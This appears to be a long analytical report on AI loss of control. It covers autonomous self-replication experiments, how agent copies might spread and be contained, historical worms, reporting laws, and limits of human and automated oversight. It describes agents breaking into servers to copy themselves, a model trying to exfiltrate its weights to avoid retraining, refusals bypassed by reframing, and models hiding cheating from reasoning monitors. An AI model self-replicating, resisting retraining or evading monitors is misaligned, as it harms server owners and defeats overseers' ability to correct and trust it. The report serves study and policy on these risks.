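| Pay for it or seize it | Earn or steal money, or break into servers | The person can pay at first |
| Run | Recreate the developer's private software, or find a substitute | Use free public software |
| Avoid removal | Hide from a developer that knows the model well | Hide, or rely on the person to start it again |
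| Copy again | Move the same large file | Move a smaller file, or download it again |

A hosted model usually has no access to its own weights. The agent's program sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, so even when an agent breaks into another company's computer, the model still runs on the developer's servers. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face by shutting down its own models.

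The size of the model's weights is another obstacle. Suppose a hosted model has 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The weights fill 2 terabytes, and holding them in memory takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If the developer let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that store the weights, copying them out would take 200 days. An escaping agent could get around this by installing an open-weight model elsewhere and giving it the same instructions. The new system would be less capable, but the owner of the server it occupied would have much the same problem as if the original model had copied itself there.

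### From separate skills to a complete copy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of tests called RepliBench that separately measure the skills an AI system would need to spread: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a computer, installing them on another, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the tries are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten means a success rate of only about 7% per try.

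Scores on such tests have risen quickly. AISI's measure of self-replication skills went from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the skills it tracks are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". An agent also has to succeed at every step. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

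*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan et al., 2025) had already tested the copying step alone. An agent using a model with 32 billion parameters copied itself to a second computer in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to that computer. An agent spreading without permission would have to rent or break into the second computer.

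In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published results from over 1,000 experiments that combined the break-in with the copying. In each, an agent received one instruction to break into a named computer and install a full copy of a model there, with no further help. The researchers counted a run as a success if the copy answered questions.

The main model tested was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that ran on two Nvidia H100 chips. It refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. In the other 47, it produced a working copy nine times, or 19%. The agent broke in and gained full control of the target in 64% of those 47 runs, but it then had to pass the job of copying to a second agent, which in many runs never started or could not find the model's files.

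A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, did better, making 16 copies in 48 runs on a single older chip. The researchers also tested hosted models, which installed Qwen's weights because they could not copy their own. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, up from 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, and GPT-5 in none.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to one in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, though the last copy was still working and could have continued.

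These results show that a chain of copies is possible, but not that one could spread across the internet today. The researchers built the target computers to be vulnerable. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally use. Breaking in gave the agent login details that real websites rarely expose. The agent had the location of every target, and each had suitable chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think that finding powerful, reachable and poorly protected servers would probably be the main bottleneck in practice, but they did not test this.

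### How many attempts would a copy need?

Like an outbreak of disease, a population of AI copies can keep growing only if each copy produces more than one successor on average. That average is the number of times each copy tries to replicate before somebody removes it, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. With a 19% chance, five attempts give an average of 0.95 successors and six give 1.14, so each copy needs at least six attempts for the population to keep growing.

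The answer changes a good deal with the test used.

| Model and target | Working copies | Attempts needed to average more than one successor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first target | 16 of 48 (33%) | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 9 of 47 (19%) | 6 |
| The same, counting refusals | 9 of 124 (7%) | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second target | 10 of 114 (9%) | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third target | 6 of 94 (6%) | 16 |
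| The same, counting refusals | 6 of 421 (1.4%) | 71 |

Nine successes are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 47 is about 10% to 33%, so the number of attempts could be anywhere from 4 to 10.

In the last row, Qwen3.5 refused in 78% of runs at the third target, so a chain might have stopped because a copy refused to continue. But refusals are a weak defence against a person who launches the model deliberately, because fine-tuning can remove them. Air and colleagues found that just describing the task as a competition or a safety test could also get around them.

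An average of more than one successor per copy does not guarantee growth. If each copy makes six independent attempts, each with a 19% chance of success, about 28% of copies (0.81⁶) would leave no successor. A line that starts from one copy would eventually die out about 72% of the time. If somebody launched ten copies at once, all ten lines would die out only about 4% of the time. A person can also try again after a failure, but an escaped model cannot if its only copy has been deleted.

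Several things would make spreading harder than in Palisade's tests. Most servers lack the right chips, and many that have them are well protected. If only one in a hundred of the servers an agent tried resembled Palisade's targets, and it could not copy itself to any of the others, a copy would need 527 attempts instead of six. Targets would also run out as copies occupied them and owners fixed the flaws.

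Other changes would make spreading easier. Air and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for the task or tailor the surrounding software to it, and doing either might raise the success rate. At Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, two attempts would be enough. An agent could also rent computers instead of breaking into them. Air and colleagues put the rent for the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and more to pay for another copy.

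Time is probably not the main constraint. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. Ten days would allow at least 240 attempts. However, an intruder that occupies a company's most expensive chips is easier to notice than one that reads email, because the company's work slows down.

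### What earlier computer worms did

Self-replicating programs are much older than language models. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Within a day it had infected thousands of computers, by common estimates about a tenth of the internet. Morris had not meant to disable them. His worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators could not block it by making their computers falsely report a copy. This happened so often that the extra copies overwhelmed the machines.

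A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but network congestion delayed it until it was too late to help. Some administrators had disconnected their computers, which protected the machines from the worm but cut the administrators off from the people working on a repair. Experts still brought the outbreak under control within days because every copy used the same few flaws.

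Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was harder to remove. It infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had released a fix the month before. Infected machines looked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out the list in advance and registered the addresses first. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, so the coalition had to enlist the organisations that manage internet addresses in more than a hundred countries. It largely succeeded in cutting the creators off from the infected machines, but more than a million computers were still infected three years later because their owners had not removed the worm.

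An AI model would be harder to copy and run than Conficker, which was a file of less than a megabyte that could run on an ordinary office computer. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and need specialised chips. But the method that worked against Conficker would be less effective against an AI agent, because each copy has its own weights and can plan its next step without outside instructions. The agents in Palisade's tests also installed themselves in different ways, so repairing one flaw or searching for one file would not necessarily stop them all.

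### Would a model try to spread?

Palisade told its agents to replicate, so its tests measure whether they can, not whether they are inclined to. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues. For now, an AI agent is therefore more likely to start spreading because someone deliberately launches it to do so than because it does so spontaneously.

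Models have tried to copy themselves in scenarios that gave them a reason. In a 2024 study, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without such a reason. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under pressure while managing a group of servers.

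*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a similar test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the services an agent is supposed to maintain. An agent in this test might copy itself just to keep a service running, which is a less sinister motive than self-preservation, but the extra copies would still use computing power. Self-copying software such as a computer worm can also spread without any motive.

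Companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. The company later reduced this to a checkpoint, then removed replication from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a category of risks that it researches but no longer uses to decide whether to release a model. The companies may have good reasons to focus on more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks, but they relaxed these rules while models' measured ability to replicate was rising.

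### Finding and switching off the copies

AI companies are building kill switches for their systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A company's kill switch works on computers the company controls. To stop copies running elsewhere, someone has to find each one and persuade or compel the computer's owner to shut it down.

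Shutting down a server always stops the copy on it, and if people remove copies faster than new ones appear, the population shrinks. In the example with six attempts per copy, removing copies one attempt sooner would lower the average to 0.95 new copies per copy, and the copies would gradually die out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that measures such as shutting down servers become ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably, which is too strong.

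An AI agent that is copying itself moves very large files, scans for targets and keeps expensive chips busy. Defenders can look for these signs, but companies that work with AI do most of these things every day. Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers, ten of which are really AI agents, and its detector catches every agent but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 10,000 customers, and only about one in a thousand of those would be an agent. The provider could investigate further, but it could not safely cut off everyone on the list.

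Identity checks would make it harder for an AI agent to rent computers. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers do the same for their foreign customers. An agent could use a stolen identity or pay a person to open the account, though each takes time and creates evidence. Identity checks would not stop an agent from using servers it has broken into, because the account belongs to the victim.

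Isolating a network stops copies on it from reaching new targets and is much less drastic than switching everything off. For example, a hospital could disconnect its research servers while keeping patient records available. This works best if the hospital has already separated the two and can receive repairs by another route, which many organisations could not do in 1988.

A developer searching for copies of its own escaped model knows what the model is, can tell other companies what to look for, and can study the original to predict what the copies will do. When somebody launches a modified open-weight model, investigators may not know which model it is or who launched it, though they can still study the published original.

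### Preparing for an emergency

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found gaps at every stage of a response. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. There are no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Standard security tools such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

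They recommend that developers agree procedures for raising the alarm, practise them, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. This advice is sensible, and agreeing the procedures requires few resources. OpenAI's experience in summer 2026 suggests that practice matters, since its staff saw several warning signs without recognising what they meant.

The warning levels proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology could supply the missing threshold. An escaped agent that deceived its developer, acted to avoid shutdown and acquired servers without permission would show three of the institute's seven signs. Three signs in one case indicate Level 4, so the scale could justify an urgent response before the agent had done much damage. But the institute left specific countermeasures to later publications, and a government would still have to decide who acts at each level.

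Officials would also need to know who was behind an attack. In a RAND exercise, described in the organization's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. If officials mistook an escaped model for a foreign government's weapon, they might retaliate against a country whose help they needed. Someone who deliberately launched an agent would have good reason to encourage that mistake.

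Some governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing these incidents is a start, but it does not show that anyone could find and remove thousands of copies of an AI system that had spread.

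### Last resorts

In November 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND examined what could be done about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He considered only measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with global reach: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. All three have uncertain chances of success and risk serious collateral damage.

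A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a vast area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable power grids, water systems and hospitals, and a well-shielded data centre might outlast them. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

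Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but no single switch can do it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, in countries that may not cooperate. Copies already running would keep running, and could start spreading again when the connection returned. The shutdown would also stop payments and deliveries, and cut off the engineers trying to remove the copies.

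The AI built to fight the rogue system would have to spread to many of the same computers, which would create a second control problem. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2003, when somebody released a worm called Welchia that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself, including the US Navy's. A more careful program could do better, particularly if owners agreed to install it, but then it would be more like ordinary antivirus software than a weapon of last resort.

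Vermeer's analysis shows how much worse the options become once copies of an AI are everywhere. If a hundred servers were disconnected on the first day, their owners would lose some work, which is trivial compared with the damage from any of his three options. But he deliberately left out more local measures, so his analysis does not show that the choice is between a rogue AI and a nuclear explosion.

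### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and such breaches explicitly include a model copying its own weights to outside computers.

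These deadlines are better suited to learning from an incident than to stopping one. Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes per step. At that pace, and with a steady supply of targets, it could complete 27 steps in 24 hours, 134 in five days and about 400 in 15 days. A developer could warn others sooner, and its own interests might push it to do so or to keep quiet.

The definitions also leave a gap. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone might fit neither description, though a warning would be most useful at that point. A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed a much wider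 definition. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it would cover a system that operates beyond its intended scope or subverts shutdown mechanisms. The bill has not become law.

Fewer laws require a way to shut a model down. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that lets the people overseeing them interrupt them. It also lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, but the governor vetoed it. Even that requirement would have covered only copies the developer controlled, because no law can give a developer the ability to shut down a copy on somebody else's computer.

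The developer of an open-weight model may also have nothing to report, because it cannot see what happens on other people's machines. Deliberately launching a spreading agent that breaks into computers is a crime in most countries, and a US court convicted Morris in 1990 for releasing his worm. But a person who launches such an agent is unlikely to report it. The first warning would probably have to come from the owner of a hijacked server or the company renting out the chips, but California's law and the EU's code place reporting duties on developers.

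## How well can people oversee systems faster or more capable than they are?

Laws that make developers report or shut down a dangerous AI system help only if somebody notices the danger. Human overseers have to see what the system is doing, understand it, have the time and authority to override or halt it, and then intervene correctly. An overseer who meets each of these four conditions 90% of the time will meet all of them only about 66% of the time, if the conditions are independent.

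OpenAI detected the Hugging Face intrusion late mostly because it failed to see and understand what was happening. Oversight can also fail after someone understands the problem, if they lack the authority or time to act. A bank employee may understand that an AI system is wrongly refusing a loan but have no authority to approve it, and a person watching a program that trades shares in milliseconds may be too slow to intervene. Faster systems leave overseers less time, and more capable ones are harder to understand.

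### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust such output too much. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system safely.

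Article 14 covers overseers' understanding and authority but includes little about their time to intervene. It requires developers to make correct intervention possible, not to show that real overseers intervene correctly.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But they look at the same images and know that a computer suggested the match, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes.

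These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields, such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems in the listed fields that are on the market before the 2027 date will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the agents in OpenAI's July tests.

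### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had a detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough for meaningful control, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to the result without controlling it.

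They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If a change in the facts gave those people reason to want something else, the system would change its behaviour too. Their example of a tracking failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It worked well on its usual pictures, but it relied on snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

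The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think the commander is responsible for using it, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

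Under this account, a commander can control a weapon without approving each attack, provided that the weapon tracks the right reasons and the commander understands it. People can also make tracking easier by changing the surroundings, for example by giving a separate lane to self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. But meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour, because a weapon that carries out a commander's deliberate war crime may meet both conditions.

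For AI agents, the tracing condition is easier to arrange, since a company can train someone and put them in charge. The tracking condition is harder to establish because it depends on what an agent would do in circumstances nobody has tested.

### How people perform as supervisors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including unforeseen emergencies, to human operators. Because machines do most of the work, operators get less practice, even though emergencies demand more skill than ordinary work. Bainbridge also cited research showing that when little happens on a display, even motivated people can watch it closely for only about half an hour. If a computer decides faster than the operator and considers more factors, the operator cannot check each decision in real time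 and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

Doctors may lose skill after working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

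Automation bias can affect people who still have their skills. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did not reliably catch the wrong suggestions.

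People also miss problems that a machine fails to flag. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that people with a usually reliable computer aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for people without one. When companies use software to decide which AI actions a person should look at, that person may likewise assume that the rest are safe.

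In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green used evidence of this kind to criticise laws that rely on oversight. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and shifts blame to the employees who operate them. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and that the public should then review the plan.

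*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, the largest body of evidence on joint performance. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content such as text.

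A person overseeing a more accurate system can make its results worse. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and its overseer 70%. If the overseer cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong and replaces a random tenth of them with their own, their combined accuracy falls to 88%. Overriding the AI helps only if the overseer does better than the AI in the cases they choose to override. This is also why the robot in the off-switch game had less reason to wait for a person who often made mistakes.

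A later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), found a similar pattern with a language model. Doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The doctors had received no special training in using GPT-4, so they might have done better with training.

These experiments measure average accuracy, but safety often depends on rare, severe mistakes. A company might sensibly accept an overseer who makes an agent's ordinary work slightly worse if that person reliably stops it from deleting the customer database. None of the experiments tested whether overseers catch such mistakes, and Bainbridge expected people to miss rare faults.

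### More actions than people can check

An overseer who never tired or made a mistake would still need time. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, and each makes one decision an hour that takes a person two minutes to review. The reviews take 60,000 minutes every hour, so 1,000 people have to be reviewing at all times. Staffing this around the clock would take 4,200 employees working 40 hours a week.

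Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. The company analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions from that month. Checking them all at two minutes each would have taken about 45,000 people working around the clock for the month.

Anthropic therefore uses software for nearly all of this checking. A monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked some 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. These go through further automated review before about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports.

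People can look closely at 50 cases a week, but they see only what the software selects. The number of blocked actions does not show how many harmful ones got through. If one decision in a million were harmful and the monitor caught 95% of those, it would still have let about 50 through in August.

Checking a random sample of decisions would help measure what the monitor misses, unless the misses are very rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in a million is harmful, reviewers would have to check about three million decisions and find no harmful ones. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours of work. Random checks are therefore useful for finding common faults, but preventing rare disasters requires limiting what the agents can do.

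*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews). When the company reached the target after ten months, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

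| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total also grew, these percentages imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Much of the extra human review was approval without comment.

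He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that the company later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality and suggests that some of the earlier reviews were unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about safety, since changes with hidden security flaws or hard-to-maintain code may not be reversed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a larger but less careful comparison from the software company Faros AI, in which teams using a lot of AI merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% more time on review, while bugs rose by 9%.

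*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some programmers want people involved at every step, while others see human deliberation as the bottleneck. The company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code at all. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent approve its actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, instead of checking each action. This saves time, but it requires them to notice problems, and the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, to over 45 minutes.

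### Using weaker systems to judge stronger ones

Scalable oversight is a family of methods in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, an AI critic might point out flaws in a long program so that a person has to check only those. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides. Researchers hope that exposing a false argument is easier than finding the truth unaided.

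Some experiments suggest that debate between AI models can help people judge questions the models know more about. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after following a debate between two models that had read the story, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the story, and many disputes about an AI agent's plans lack evidence that is as easy to check.

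Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and system grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". They used the results to give each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. They then compared these ratings with a measure of general ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

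In an Elo system, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is Houdini's lead in rating points. The chance is 50% when their ratings are equal and about 9% when Houdini leads by 400 points. A 400-point gap in general ability does not always produce a 400-point gap in a particular game, because ability matters more in some games than in others and some games are easier for one side. The researchers used the trends from the four games to estimate how often oversight would succeed at a 400-point gap in general ability.

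| Game | What Houdini does | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides its role from players who vote to expel it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious function in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but it is hardly better than chance because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimates for all four games fall further when the gap is wider.

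These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. The table below applies the researchers' formula to two hypothetical games with a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game in either role.

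| Steps | Neither role has an advantage | The Guard has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In the even game, splitting the gap in two gives the Guard a 24% chance at each step, but only a 6% chance of succeeding at both. When the game favours the Guard, two steps are better than one because the Guard has a 76% chance at each, but adding more steps lowers the overall chance of success again. Nested oversight therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer, which gives developers a reason to arrange work so that cheating is hard and checking is easy.

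Some trends were more encouraging than the success rates. In Debate and Wargames, Guards did better as they became more capable, while Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from greater capability, but mainly because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. They were no better at hiding the working ones.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified. The models were deceptive only because their prompts told them to be, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and a language model decided whether the fictional AI had escaped. The researchers also tested single steps of oversight and calculated the results of a chain from them, though in a chain one mistake might make the next more likely.

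A real overseer would have some advantages that the Guards lacked. A company can run suspicious code on an isolated computer, or stop an agent without first proving that it is malicious. But it also has to find the rare harmful action among millions of harmless ones. The percentages are best read as a warning that oversight doesn't automatically keep pace with capability, not as estimates of the chance that a company will lose control.

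Even oversight that usually works may eventually fail if people have to repeat it. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after 69 generations. With a 10% chance each time, it would take seven generations.

### Can overseers trust what they see?

Developers test models before relying on them, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In its 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said the model often remarked that it thought it was being tested. When researchers weakened the internal signals associated with this suspicion, it misbehaved more in some tests. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training models to avoid covert rule-breaking made it much rarer, but the models also more often mentioned being tested. Part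 of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

A model can recognise a test without trying to deceive anyone. Many tests are obviously artificial, and a model's training data may describe similar ones. Whatever the cause, good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic and monitoring models after deployment. Whether anyone could prove that a model will behave well in every situation is a separate, mathematical question.

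Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. In 2025 OpenAI tested this on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. A weaker model caught about 95% of the cheating when it read the reasoning and about 60% when it saw only the actions. This is one of the better results for weak overseers. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion also relied on the agents' written reasoning to find out why the agents had attacked.

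A model's written reasoning is useful for oversight only while it remains readable and matches what the model is doing. When OpenAI trained a model to avoid reasoning that a monitor would flag, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints to the answers. When it used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI and Apollo Research also found passages in which a model used ordinary words in strange ways that were hard to interpret. Training that rewards only the final answer does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning clear to people, so longer training could make the reasoning harder to understand.

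Developers can slow this decline by not punishing models for what they write in their reasoning, and by measuring before each release how well a monitor can follow that reasoning. But a company may be able to make a model cheaper or more capable by letting its reasoning become unreadable. A company that does this should have to show that it has another way to oversee the model that works as well.

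### Losing control through dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control gradually, without any AI system breaking a rule. It observes that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, those institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests.

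"Gradual Disempowerment" compares societies that rely on AI labor with states that live on oil revenue. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, whereas one funded by oil can neglect them more easily. AI could similarly weaken the reasons many institutions have to look after people, and do so in all of them at once. A company that replaced its employees might spend part of the profits lobbying for weaker rules, which would help other companies do the same. Each decision could look sensible to the person who made it, and no AI system would have to seek power.

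This extends the usual meaning of loss of control, since every system might still obey its owner. It is closer to losing control over how AI is used than over how it behaves, except that no particular person or group takes that control away. Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, but little of the process they describe has happened yet. The comparison with oil is also imperfect, because some oil-rich countries, such as Norway, are well-governed democracies. This suggests that institutions established before the wealth arrives can make a large difference.

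One reply is that people can keep authority without checking every action. Shareholders appoint directors, hire auditors and can replace the management without reading the company's contracts. Parliaments control armies in much the same way. People could likewise decide what AI systems are for, limit their powers, and have independent organisations look for problems. This fits Green's proposal for institutional oversight and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that control does not require directing each act.

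AI companies have begun to allow some outside scrutiny. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. Outsiders can find mistakes that a company misses or doesn't want to find. When METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was about how much AI could speed up the company's research, so the error affected evidence about a serious risk.

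People can keep authority over work they delegate, but auditors and parliaments also depend on people inside the organisations they supervise. An accountant can report a fraud, and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order. If AI agents did these jobs, overseers would lose such reports and refusals unless the agents reliably provided them. Overseers would also need people who still understood the work well enough to ask the right questions, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that such skills can fade quickly.

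The authority to switch off a system is also of little use to people who can't manage without it. A hospital board may have the legal right to switch off the AI system that schedules its operations, but it will hesitate if no employee remembers how to do the scheduling. The board could keep that option practical by having staff run the schedule themselves for one week each year. This would make the hospital somewhat less efficient, so a hospital that skipped it would look better run until it needed to switch the system off.

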